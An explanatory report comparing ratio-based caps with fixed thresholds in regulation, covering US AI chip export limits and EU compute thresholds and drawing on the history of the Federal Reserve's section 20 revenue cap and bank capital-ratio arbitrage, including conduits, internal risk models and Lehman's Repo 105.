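# Ratio-based caps and fixed thresholds in AI regulation, and how firms change the denominator

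## Ratio limits and fixed thresholds: definitions and arithmetic

Regulators usually set numerical limits in one of two ways. A ratio limit sets the permitted amount as a share of another quantity, often one of the firm's own, such as its sales, assets or total computing power. A fixed threshold is the same number for every firm. US export rules on AI chips now include both. Since January 2026, exporters who want a favourable review of a licence application to sell certain chips to China have had to show that their shipments there are no more than 50 percent of their shipments of the same chip to US customers. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, a unit of computing power.

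Under the 50 percent limit, the amount that China may buy rises with every chip sold to an American customer, while the 12 million threshold stays the same until the government changes it. Most other differences between the two designs, including how firms get around them, follow from this one.

Banking, labour law and climate policy have long records of how firms respond to both ratio limits and fixed thresholds. There is hardly any such record for the AI rules, because most are recent and the US government never enforced one of the most ambitious, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

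### Terms and units

A ratio limit restricts or requires one quantity, the numerator, relative to another, the denominator. A cap sets a maximum for the ratio, such as the 50 percent limit on chips for China. A floor sets a minimum, such as a requirement that a bank fund at least a given share of its assets with its owners' money.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. It equals the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of these chips add up to 12 million TPP.

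TPP describes hardware. Rules on AI models measure work done, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold for AI models at 10^25 FLOP. Chips totalling 12 million TPP, working at peak speed on 16-bit numbers, would need about five months to perform that many operations.

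Companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, and each law has its own test of control. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. For example, Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that the customer for chips in a Norwegian data centre was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese group ByteDance. US chip rules classify such a customer by its parent rather than its address. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that sales to subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence even when the subsidiary is outside China (Tolomia, 2026).

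### The arithmetic of a ratio

Call the restricted quantity N, the denominator D and the permitted share r. If the denominator is a separate quantity, which does not include N, the cap is

N ≤ rD

and one more unit of D permits r more units of N.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set a 50 percent limit in its January 2026 chip rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The numerator is the TPP of a chip exported to China or Macau. The denominator is the TPP of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from the product's launch to the date of the licence application. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, took an estimate of two million H200s sold so far and assumed that 85 percent had gone to American customers, which gives 1.7 million chips in the United States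 and a limit of 850,000 for China. Each additional H200 sold in the United States raises the limit by half a chip.

Many caps are worded differently. They limit the restricted quantity to a share of a total that includes it, as when a firm may earn no more than a tenth of its revenue from some activity. If M is the firm's other business, the cap is

N / (N + M) ≤ r

Multiplying out gives N ≤ rN + rM, and collecting the N terms gives

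N ≤ rM / (1 − r)

Under a cap of 10 percent of total business, a firm that does 900 units of other business may do 100 units of the restricted kind, since 100 is a tenth of 1,000. If its other business doubles to 1,800 units, it may do 200. Each additional unit of other business allows a ninth of a restricted unit, rather than a tenth, because restricted business also counts toward the total.

At low percentages the wording hardly matters. At high ones it matters a great deal:

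| Cap | Restricted units permitted per 1,000 other units, separate denominator | Restricted units permitted per 1,000 other units, restricted quantity inside the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 53 |
| 10% | 100 | 111 |
| 25% | 250 | 333 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 |

If the chip rule had limited China to 50 percent of American and Chinese shipments combined, it would have allowed China 1.7 million H200s instead of 850,000, based on the CNAS estimate of 1.7 million American shipments.

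By the same algebra, when the restricted quantity counts toward the total, a firm at its cap needs (1 − r)/r more ordinary units for each additional restricted unit. That is nineteen at a 5 percent cap, nine at 10 percent and one at 50 percent. A firm at a 10 percent cap that has to win those nine units from real customers, perhaps at a loss, will do so only if the restricted business is very profitable. If it can move them over from a sister company at no cost, the cap does little to limit the restricted business.

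Raising the denominator to make room in this way is called denominator inflation. A floor creates the opposite incentive, to shrink the denominator. Suppose a bank has 80 units of capital and 1,000 units of assets, a ratio of 8 percent, and must meet a floor of 10 percent. It can raise 20 more units of capital, which its shareholders may resist, or cut its measured assets by 200 units, since 80 is 10 percent of 800. The cut in assets is ten times as large as the increase in capital, but it may be much easier to make.

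So a firm under a cap benefits from a larger denominator, and a firm under a floor benefits from a smaller one. A cap and a floor can share a denominator. An AI developer that has promised to spend at least a certain share of its computing power on safety research has a reason to count its total computing power narrowly. A cap on the share it may place in foreign data centres would give it a reason to count that total as broadly as it can.

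### Ways to move a ratio

If the firm with 900 ordinary units, 100 restricted units and a 10 percent cap wants to do 150 units of restricted business, it has five ways to do so.

- It can grow. With 450 more ordinary units its total comes to 1,500, and 150 is a tenth of that. Whoever wrote the rule presumably expected this, or at least accepted it.
- It can reclassify. With 900 ordinary and 150 restricted units the total is 1,050, of which 105 may be restricted. The firm needs to have only 45 units relabelled as ordinary. Those 45 labels do the work of 450 units of real growth.
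- It can use timing. If the regulator checks the ratio on the last day of each quarter, the firm can do 150 units for most of the quarter and drop back to 100 for that day, or take on extra ordinary business for a few days. This is window dressing. Averaging over the whole period makes it harder. So does a running total like the one in the chip rule, although an exporter can still choose when to apply.
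- It can move business between affiliates. A sister company transfers 450 ordinary units onto the capped company's books, and the group as a whole does no more ordinary business than before. This works if the cap applies to a single subsidiary and fails if it applies to the whole group.
- It can get the definition changed. If the regulator agrees to widen the denominator, narrow the numerator or lift the cap to 14.3 percent, the firm needs to do nothing else. Lobbying of this kind is lawful and often quite open, and the firm's critics and its lawyers will disagree about whether to call it gaming.

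Only growth makes a lasting change to the firm's ordinary business. How much a firm can use the other routes depends on who produces the figures and who can check them. Under the chip rule, the exporter supplies the shipment data itself, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

### Ways to stay under a fixed line

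A fixed threshold has no denominator, so a firm cannot get under it by inflating one. The firm can only keep the counted quantity low or make it look low.

The simplest way to avoid a fixed threshold is to stay just below it. Often a firm one unit below the threshold has none of the duties, while a firm one unit above has all of them. Firms that would otherwise have ended up slightly over therefore have a reason to stay slightly under, which leads to bunching, an unusual number of firms just below the threshold. Whether that is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler regard training compute as fairly hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a less capable and less risky model. If the measured quantity tracks the danger closely, a firm that stays below the threshold has done roughly what the regulator wanted. If the threshold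 counts employees and the regulator doesn't want firms to be smaller, staying below it is a loss with no regulatory benefit.

An operator can also split a data centre to stay under a threshold. For example, one that provides Chinese customers with 20 million TPP could become two that provide 10 million each. Regulators usually counter this with an aggregation rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. An operator can still avoid aggregation by actually separating its sites, but its customers then can't use them as one large machine, as they would want to for training a large model.

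The last way is to substitute something that the rule does not count, or counts too lightly. Most of a model's training compute goes into pre-training, the long initial run on a very large dataset. Developers then improve the model with shorter rounds of further training and other techniques. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this later work can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while usually using only about 1 percent as much compute as the initial run. They would still exclude it from the count, partly because developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include it. At 1 percent, including the later work barely changes the total, so the count does not reflect how much that work can improve the model. The 1 percent figure dates from 2024, and the choice will matter more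 if developers put more compute into later training.

### The case for each design

Ratios are useful because they adjust to a firm's size. A floor set as a ratio requires more of a large firm than of a small one, a cap set as a ratio rises as a firm grows, and regulators don't need to set a new number every few years. Ratios also suit relative goals. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions on chip sales to China are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States, and a share of American shipments is a natural way to express that aim.

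However, a ratio cap does not limit the total. A 10 percent cap allows 100 restricted units to a firm with 900 other units, and 10,000 to a firm with 90,000. If the harm comes from the absolute amount, the larger firm may do a hundred times as much harm and still comply. Competitors also notice that the cap gives the largest firm the largest allowance.

A fixed number can cap a total, as a quota of chips per country does, but more often it determines who has to comply. Above the 12 million TPP threshold, for example, a supplier must apply for a licence, and the government decides case by case. Supporters of training-compute thresholds treat them as a filter that picks out a few expensive models for closer scrutiny and spares small companies and academic researchers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes this view. A fixed threshold is also easier to enforce than a ratio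 because the regulator has to verify one quantity instead of two.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects global spending on AI training, divides it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counts the models that would exceed various thresholds. Its median forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. The annual increase in that median also grows, from 22 models in 2025 to 48 in 2028. The paper also tests a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. The median forecast for that threshold stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. The ranges are wide (6 to 35 for the relative threshold), and the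 counts are more likely too low than too high because the underlying database leaves out many smaller models. Across the whole range of projections, the count rises under the fixed threshold and stays flat under the relative one.

A fixed threshold on training compute also becomes too high as algorithms improve. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model three years later with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold would then miss new models as capable as those it was written for, while covering a growing number that are no longer remarkable. This is why Heim and Koessler find no obvious direction for updates. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of modest developers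 above it is a reason to raise it, as would be any evidence that the models it covers pose little risk.

Kumar and Manning distinguish a fixed threshold that regulators revise, which is the EU's approach, from one that moves automatically because the rule ties it to the largest model. They think even the second kind would need manual revision. They leave the choice open because it depends on whether a model's danger comes from the compute used to train it or from how close it is to the frontier. If the danger comes from compute, a relative threshold has a flaw. The largest model sets the denominator for everyone, so when someone trains a model ten times larger, the threshold rises tenfold, and developers of smaller models can fall outside the rule without having made anything safer.

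## The revenue cap on US banks' securities subsidiaries, 1987 to 1999

From 1987 the Federal Reserve Board, which regulates the holding companies that own US banks, capped the share of revenue that a bank's sister company could earn from underwriting most kinds of securities. An underwriter buys a new issue of stocks or bonds from the issuer, resells it to investors, and takes the loss if the price falls in between. The restricted revenue counted toward the total, as in the second formula above. The Board knew from the start that a holding company could increase that total by moving unrestricted business into the sister company, so it added a second limit. A court struck down the second limit within a year.

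### From "engaged principally" to 5 percent

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 was meant to separate commercial from investment banking. Section 16 barred banks from underwriting most securities, with exceptions for US government bonds and the general obligation bonds of states and cities. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with any firm "engaged principally" in underwriting or selling securities. An affiliate, such as a sister company, could therefore do some underwriting, but the statute set no numerical limit.

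On 30 April 1987, the Federal Reserve Board voted three to two to let Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust use subsidiaries to underwrite and deal in commercial paper (companies' short-term debt), mortgage-backed securities and municipal revenue bonds, which cities repay from a project's income. In its order, printed in the Federal Reserve Bulletin (1987), the Board interpreted the statute's wording as a percentage limit.

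The Board began by reading "securities" in section 20 to mean only those that banks could not underwrite themselves. It called these "ineligible" and government bonds "eligible". This reading helped the banks more than anything the Board did later, because the subsidiaries then dealt only in government securities and would have exceeded any limit if that business had counted as restricted. Instead, it counted only in the denominator of the revenue ratio. The Securities Industry Association, a trade body for brokers and underwriters, sued. It argued that in 1936 the Board had exempted federal bonds from section 32, a similar provision, and would not have needed to if the word "securities" already excluded them. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the Second Circuit appeals court faulted the Board for not addressing this point but adopted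 the Board's reading after its own review of the history.

The banks wanted "engaged principally" to mean a firm's largest activity, or more than half of its business. The Board read it as any substantial activity. Few large investment houses would have met the banks' definition because they did so many things, and the court noted that under it a bank could have affiliated with Merrill Lynch.

To decide how much was substantial, the Board drew on its practice under section 32, where it had usually set the limit at 10 percent of revenue. It set a permissible range of 5 to 10 percent of a subsidiary's gross revenue, averaged over any two years, and started at 5. J.P. Morgan had asked for 15 percent and for permission to pool the revenue of two subsidiaries. The Board refused the pooling because section 20 applies to each company separately. A holding company therefore could not include a sister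 company's revenue in the denominator, but it could move the sister company's business into the subsidiary.

### How a transfer enlarged the denominator

Suppose a holding company owns a subsidiary that earns $90 million a year from government bonds and a bank whose own government-bond desk earns $180 million. Under a 10 percent cap, the subsidiary may earn $10 million from ineligible securities, a tenth of its $100 million total revenue. The company then moves the bank's desk into the subsidiary, which raises the subsidiary's eligible revenue to $270 million. The subsidiary may now earn $30 million from ineligible securities, a tenth of $300 million, although the group as a whole still earns the same $270 million from government bonds.

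| Cap | When the Board allowed it | Ineligible revenue permitted before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | April 1987 | $4.7 million | $14.2 million |
| 10% | September 1989 | $10 million | $30 million |
| 25% | March 1997 | $30 million | $90 million |

At every stage the transfer triples the allowance. The two increases in the cap together raise it a little over sixfold.

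A subsidiary could also raise the denominator, its gross revenue, by borrowing money to buy Treasury bonds. Gross revenue is measured before expenses, so the interest on the bonds counted in full. If a subsidiary borrowed $1 billion at 7.9 percent and bought Treasury bonds that paid 8 percent, it would earn only $1 million a year after paying interest on the loan, but its gross revenue would rise by $80 million. Under a 10 percent cap, that would allow another $8.9 million of ineligible revenue.

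### The market-share cap and the 1988 ruling

The applicants had formed their subsidiaries largely by moving government-securities departments out of their banks, with the Board's permission. In a footnote to the 1987 order, the Board accepted that such transfers could mean the "deliberate creation of a large base of eligible activity". It responded with a second limit, under which a subsidiary could underwrite no more than 5 percent of all the securities of a given type that US firms had underwritten in the previous calendar year. A parallel limit covered the amount a subsidiary held for dealing.

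The market-share limit was also a ratio, but its denominator was the whole market, which a holding company could not enlarge by moving a department from its bank to its subsidiary. If US firms had underwritten $100 billion of municipal revenue bonds in one year, a subsidiary could underwrite up to $5 billion the next year, however much Treasury business it had taken over from its bank.

The banks challenged the market-share cap, and on 8 February 1988 the Second Circuit struck it down while upholding the revenue test. The court found no support for the cap in section 20. Congress had known in the early 1930s that banks' share of the securities business was growing and had not legislated about it. The court reasoned that the words "engaged principally" showed Congress was worried that banks would become too involved in securities and fail as a result, and that a limit on market share did nothing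 further to address that concern. This reasoning also counts against the revenue cap when a holding company can transfer business into the subsidiary, because a 10 percent cap allows three times the exposure if the subsidiary becomes three times as large.

Security Pacific, a California holding company, complained to the same court that the revenue test favored its New York rivals, which had more government-bond business and so could do more ineligible underwriting under the same percentage. The court replied that section 20 had to set a hard limit somewhere, and that above 10 percent there was no room to adjust it for competitive inequality.

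The ruling left no limit on the absolute size of the restricted business. In 1996 a critic told the Board that several of these subsidiaries were already among the country's largest underwriters, even under a 10 percent cap. The Board answered that the court had struck down its earlier market-share test.

### How much business moved

The best evidence comes from *Bank Powers* (1990), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff interviewed officials at six holding companies with section 20 subsidiaries, as well as regional banks, investment banks and regulators. Regional bankers said they had to put ill-matched activities into one subsidiary to make its revenue large enough. The GAO observed that, to comply, a group might have to deal extensively in government bonds whether or not this suited its strategy.

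It also pointed out that a rule meant to protect banks could weaken them, because a bank that gives up a profitable activity becomes smaller, less diversified and perhaps less profitable. Federal Reserve officials conceded that moving a less risky activity out of a bank might be counter-productive, but said that the 10 percent figure was based on law rather than finance. GAO's March 1990 testimony to Congress, *Activities of Securities Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies*, listed the effect of transfers on banks among the questions for the Federal Reserve to consider.

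Transfers had costs for the holding company too. It had to deduct its investment in the subsidiary from its own regulatory capital, the owners' money that regulators require it to hold. Bankers said this made it more expensive to run other businesses there. Regional firms that did little government-bond trading also found it hard to start that business, because margins had fallen and start-up costs were high.

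This evidence doesn't show how much revenue moved, and the GAO did not estimate it. The GAO found that the subsidiaries' total revenue rose from $890 million in the first quarter of 1989 to $1.46 billion in the second, almost all of it from eligible business. Transfers could explain some of that increase, but so could new subsidiaries and ordinary growth.

The cap was not yet binding on the subsidiaries as a group. Ineligible business brought in about 3 percent of their revenue in June 1989, when the limit was 5 percent, and 1.8 percent in the third quarter. A court stay and then a congressional moratorium had delayed this business, and the first subsidiaries began it only after June 1988. So the GAO's interviews show that bankers planned around the denominator, but not how much transfers increased restricted underwriting. The economists whom the Board cited in 1996 studied other questions,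 such as whether bank affiliates had sold worse bonds than independent firms before 1933, and found no evidence that the affiliates had.

The Federal Reserve enforced the revenue limit, but transferring a government-bond desk to a subsidiary broke no rule, so an inspector checking the ratio would have had no violation to report. According to GAO's *Bank Powers*, a 1991 update of the earlier report, Federal Reserve inspectors checked whether subsidiaries kept to the limit. The Board took enforcement action against Swiss Bank Corporation for exceeding it in 1996.

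### Revenue, assets or sales volume

The applicants had proposed other measures in 1987. J.P. Morgan wanted to comply by meeting its limit on any two of three tests, based on sales volume, average assets and gross income. The Board objected that a subsidiary could then earn a substantial share of its income from ineligible securities and still comply by passing the other two tests.

The Federal Reserve Board considered sales volume the easiest measure to inflate. Government-securities dealers run a matched book, borrowing and lending against government bonds in large amounts every day, and each trade adds to volume. A dealer could also trade permitted securities more often. The banks replied that costs and legal constraints would prevent this. Average assets could understate a large underwriting business, because an underwriter may hold an issue only briefly. The Board chose revenue as the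 best indicator of an activity's importance and risk, while admitting that firms could influence that too.

In the early 1990s, it also became clear that revenue moved with interest rates even when a subsidiary did nothing different. Eligible securities tended to be shorter-term than ineligible ones, so when short-term rates fell further than long-term rates, eligible revenue shrank faster.

Suppose a subsidiary holds $1 billion of short-term Treasury securities and $100 million of long-term ineligible bonds, all paying 8 percent. It earns $80 million a year on the Treasuries and $8 million on the bonds, so the ineligible share of its revenue is 9.1 percent. Short-term rates then fall to 3 percent and long-term rates to 7 percent. Once its holdings pay the new rates, the subsidiary earns $30 million and $7 million, and the ineligible share is 18.9 percent. It is now far over a 10 percent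 cap, although the amounts invested have not changed.

In January 1993 the Board offered an indexed test as an alternative. Each quarter it published the ratios of current Treasury rates to September 1989 rates for securities of different durations, and subsidiaries could use these adjustment factors to restate their interest and dividend income at 1989 rates. In the example, the $30 million becomes $80 million again, the $7 million becomes $8 million, and the revenue ratio returns to 9.1 percent.

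The index dealt with the distortion, but by the end of 1996 only five of 41 subsidiaries used it, because the systems it required were expensive and complicated.

### The increase to 25 percent

On 20 December 1996 the Federal Reserve Board announced that it would raise the cap from 10 to 25 percent. The change took effect on 6 March 1997, but subsidiaries could use the new limit for the whole first quarter. In its Federal Register notice, *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996), the Board argued that revenue had become a poor guide to activity. In January 1989 it had allowed some subsidiaries to underwrite corporate bonds and shares, which bring higher fees than commercial paper for the same amount of work. Competition had also cut brokerage commissions, an important source of eligible revenue for firms with many retail customers. A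 subsidiary could therefore move closer to the cap without doing a larger share of restricted business.

Banks asked the Board to add a test based on assets or sales volume, and several wanted a limit of about 49 percent. The Board kept revenue as the only measure and abolished the index. It said the higher cap and a ruling earlier in 1996, which counted interest on most investment-grade debt as eligible revenue, had dealt with interest-rate distortion. The ruling removed that interest from the numerator but left total revenue unchanged. The index would have tightened the test again if short-term rates recovered, whereas the higher cap loosened it permanently.

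The Securities Industry Association objected that a 25 percent cap was too high to be consistent with other banking rules and could let banks affiliate with the largest investment houses. The Board replied that a firm with three quarters of its business elsewhere was not principally engaged in underwriting. New York's banking regulator had interpreted the same words in state law that way in 1986. The Board also believed that many of the affiliates Congress had in mind in 1933 would have failed a 25 percent test, though it admitted the data were sketchy. It noted that those affiliates could not have earned much from government bonds, because federal debt was small in the 1920s. By 1996 the Treasury market was a major source of eligible revenue for the largest subsidiaries. Federal borrowing had enlarged the pool of permitted business without any bank moving operations into its subsidiary.

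### The banks' defence and the repeal

The banks defended their permitted business as real. Banks and their affiliates made up 17 of the 40 primary dealers in government securities when the Board issued its 1987 order, and the Board had let holding companies put such business in subsidiaries since 1978. The applicants argued that if a subsidiary earned 85 to 90 percent of its revenue from that business, its other underwriting was not substantial. A subsidiary that wins more Treasury customers and then underwrites more corporate bonds complies with the cap as the Board wrote it.

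The argument is weaker for transfers, which change the subsidiary without changing the group. Whether they count as evasion depends on what section 20 was for. If Congress wanted to keep banks away from firms that were mainly underwriters, a subsidiary with a large Treasury desk is a different kind of firm. If Congress wanted to limit the amount of underwriting risk close to a bank, the transfer raises that amount while the ratio stays the same. J.P. Morgan's president had told the Board that the company set up its government-securities subsidiary partly to have one ready if the law changed. The court did not object, since it expected any such affiliate to have a similar purpose.

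Two banking groups suggested to the GAO that the cap could apply to the revenue of the whole holding company. Moving a government-bond desk into the securities subsidiary would then not have raised the allowance, but the allowance would have been far larger. Under a 10 percent cap, a group with $5 billion of revenue could have earned $500 million from ineligible securities.

Congress repealed section 20 in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of November 1999, which removed the legal basis for the revenue test. The Securities Industry Association had warned in 1996 that banks would have little reason to support new legislation if the Federal Reserve Board gave them most of what they wanted by rule, but Congress acted within three years. In March 2000 the Board's *Membership of State Banking Institutions in the Federal Reserve System* (2000) set out interim rules under the act for state-chartered member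 banks that wanted to own financial subsidiaries directly.

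## Bank capital ratios and risk-weighted assets

Capital rules set a minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets. This gives bank holding companies a reason to shrink the denominator, whereas the revenue cap encouraged them to enlarge its denominator. Capital is mainly money that shareholders have invested and profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses first. If a bank has $8 of capital behind $100 of loans, it can lose $8 on those loans before depositors lose anything.

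To work out its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that stands for its risk and adds up the results. The floor is then

K / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) ≥ 8%

where K is capital, each A is an amount lent or invested, and each w is its risk weight. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the 8 percent minimum in 1988. Its first weights were crude. Loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of zero, home mortgages 50 percent, and loans to companies 100 percent, whatever the company. Regulators have since added further requirements on top of the minimum, but banks still divide by risk-weighted assets to show that they meet them.

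### The same $100 under two weights

Under the standard US risk weight of 100 percent, $100 of loans to a large, financially sound company adds $100 to a bank's risk-weighted assets. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long-awaited Basel III endgame reproposal*, a proposal that US regulators published in March 2026 could lower the weight for such investment-grade loans to 65 percent, in which case the same loans would add $65.

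| | 100% weight | 65% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | $100 | $65 |
| Capital needed at 8% | $8.00 | $5.20 |
| Ratio of a bank with $8 of capital | 8% | 12.3% |
| Loans that $8 of capital can support | $100 | $154 |

The loans and the loss if the company fails are the same in both columns. Whether 65 percent is the right weight depends on how often such companies default, and regulators who change a weight do so publicly. The problem arises when a bank can get the effect of the right-hand column through its own decisions, which is usually easier than raising more capital from shareholders.

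Under the 1988 weights, a bank could take more risk without changing the denominator. A loan to a strong company and a loan to a weak one both required $8 of capital per $100, but the weak company paid more interest, so a bank could sell the strong loan and keep the weak one. About a decade later, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, a working group of the Basel Committee, reviewed the evidence on whether banks had weakened the rule by moving to riskier assets with the same weight or through "capital arbitrage".

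### Moving loans off the balance sheet

David Jones, a Federal Reserve Board economist who took part in that review, explained capital arbitrage in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), by which he meant transactions that lower a bank's measured risk with little or no reduction in its actual risk. Many relied on securitisation, in which a bank sells a pool of loans to a shell company that pays for them by issuing bonds.

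Suppose a bank sells a $100 pool of loans and promises to bear the first $4 of losses. If pools like this one rarely lose more than $2, the bank has kept nearly all the risk. US rules at the time required a dollar of capital for each dollar of loss the bank had promised to bear, up to the usual $8, so the requirement fell from $8 to $4. It fell further if the shell company made the loans and the bank only guaranteed the first $4 of losses. Because the bank had never owned the loans, the rules treated its guarantee like a $4 loan, which required 8 percent of $4, or 32 cents, in capital. Jones called this remote origination.

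He did not think all of this arbitrage was harmful. It gave banks relief where the 8 percent charge was far too high for a safe kind of lending, and without it they might have given up the business to firms outside the rules. But banks could also use the same transactions for loans on which 8 percent was about right or too low.

The best-documented example is the asset-backed commercial paper conduit. A conduit was a bank-sponsored shell company that bought long-term loans and securities by issuing commercial paper, which it had to renew every few weeks or months. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that commercial banks had used conduits to securitise $1.3 trillion of assets while insuring them with explicit guarantees.

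A bank that promised to cover credit losses would have had to hold as much capital as if it owned the assets. Most sponsors instead promised liquidity, agreeing to buy the maturing paper if investors would not renew it, so long as the assets had not defaulted. US regulators required no capital for short-term promises of this kind until 2004, and after that a tenth of the normal amount, or 80 cents instead of $8 for $100 of company loans. Because the paper matured so quickly, investors could nearly always return it to the bank before the assets defaulted, so the liquidity promise also covered most of the credit risk.

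In August 2007 investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper. Losses from the conduits mostly stayed with the banks, as Acharya and colleagues reported in the working-paper version, and when the crisis began, shares in the banks most involved with conduits did worse than those of other banks. They also found that banks with less capital did more to structure guarantees to reduce their capital requirements. This is a correlation, and poorly capitalised banks differ from others in many ways. But it is hard to see what purpose such guarantees served except to save capital, since the banks kept the risk. Supervisors in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for loans on the balance sheet, and banks there sponsored hardly any conduits.

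US accounting standard-setters changed the rules in 2009 so that sponsors had to bring most conduits back onto their balance sheets. In January 2010 the banking regulators ended the exemption that had kept conduit assets out of the risk-weighted total.

### Risk weights from the banks' own models

The crude weights of 1988 had invited arbitrage, so the Basel Committee made them finer. Under Basel II, which it published in 2004, a bank with its supervisor's approval could estimate for itself the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then turned the estimate into a risk weight. For a company loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would expect to lose 45 percent after a default, the formula gives these results:

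| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital per $100 at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | $5.57 |
| 1.0% | 92% | $7.39 |
| 1.5% | 106% | $8.45 |
| 2.0% | 115% | $9.19 |

A bank that reports a 0.5 percent probability of default for a loan whose true probability is 1 percent reduces the capital it must hold against it by about a quarter. The same half-point error has a smaller effect on a loan that already looks risky, because required capital rises fastest when the probability of default is low. Nobody can observe the true probability for a single loan, so a supervisor can only wait and compare the estimates with actual defaults across thousands of loans.

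Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) made that comparison for Germany in *The limits of model-based regulation*. According to a Cato Institute summary, German banks could choose from 2007 between their own models and a more traditional method without models. The Bundesbank also held detailed data on individual loans. Banks that chose models moved their portfolios over in stages, so for some years a single bank had loans under both systems.

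The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates, according to an earlier version of the paper by Behn and colleagues. For the loan in the table, that is a difference of one or two rows. Loans that banks made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than the others but had lower risk weights.

Honest error does not fully explain why banks under-reported risk. Banks built their models on the calm years before 2007, and almost any model would have predicted too few defaults in the financial crisis that followed. But the under-reporting was larger at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern honest error would not produce. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their regulatory models understated, which suggests that the people who set the prices knew about the understatement. Large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones,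 which mostly had no such models.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Matthew Plosser and João Santos, 2018) compares the risk estimates that different banks report to US regulators for the same syndicated loan. The banks lend to one borrower under one contract, so differences between their estimates come from the banks, not the borrower. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true probability of default, which can't be observed. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, and the gap was wider for large, risky and opaque loans, where a supervisor would find a low estimate hardest to challenge. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rate on the loans.

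Trading desks use their own version of the measure, called value at risk. At the usual setting, it is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The Basel rules of the 1990s required capital of at least three times that figure. The multiplier rose to 3.4 if a bank's losses exceeded its value at risk on five days in a year, and increased gradually to 4 at ten days.

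A bank whose true value at risk is $100 million should hold three times that amount, or $300 million, in capital. If it reports $80 million, it holds $240 million. The multiplier rises only after losses have exceeded the reported figure on enough days. At eight such days it is 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $300 million. A bank that is short of capital this quarter may find this delay attractive. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. Under-reporting was most frequent at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

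In response, the European Central Bank reviewed the largest euro-area banks' models between 2016 and 2021. Its decisions added about €275 billion, or roughly 12 percent, to the banks' risk-weighted assets.

### Choosing the day of measurement

A bank can also adjust its balance sheet for reporting dates without changing its models or conduits. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank whose failure in September 2008 set off the worst phase of the crisis, did this with a transaction called Repo 105. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, described it in his March 2010 report.

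In an ordinary repo, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. This is effectively a loan, and accountants treat it as one, so the securities stay on the balance sheet. Lehman usually handed over about $102 of securities for $100 of cash. In Repo 105 it handed over $105, and argued that the larger margin meant it had given up control of the securities and could book a sale. It then used the cash to pay off other debts, which shrank its balance sheet. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again and bought the securities back.

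At the end of the second quarter of 2008, Lehman had used Repo 105 transactions to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet. It reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, but the figure would have been 13.9 without them. No US law firm would give an opinion that the transactions were true sales, so Lehman got one from a firm in London and routed the deals through its British affiliate.

Lehman used Repo 105 to manage the leverage ratio that investors and rating agencies watched, which was not risk-weighted. The transactions mostly involved liquid, high-quality securities with low risk weights, so they improved this ratio far more than they would have improved a risk-weighted one.

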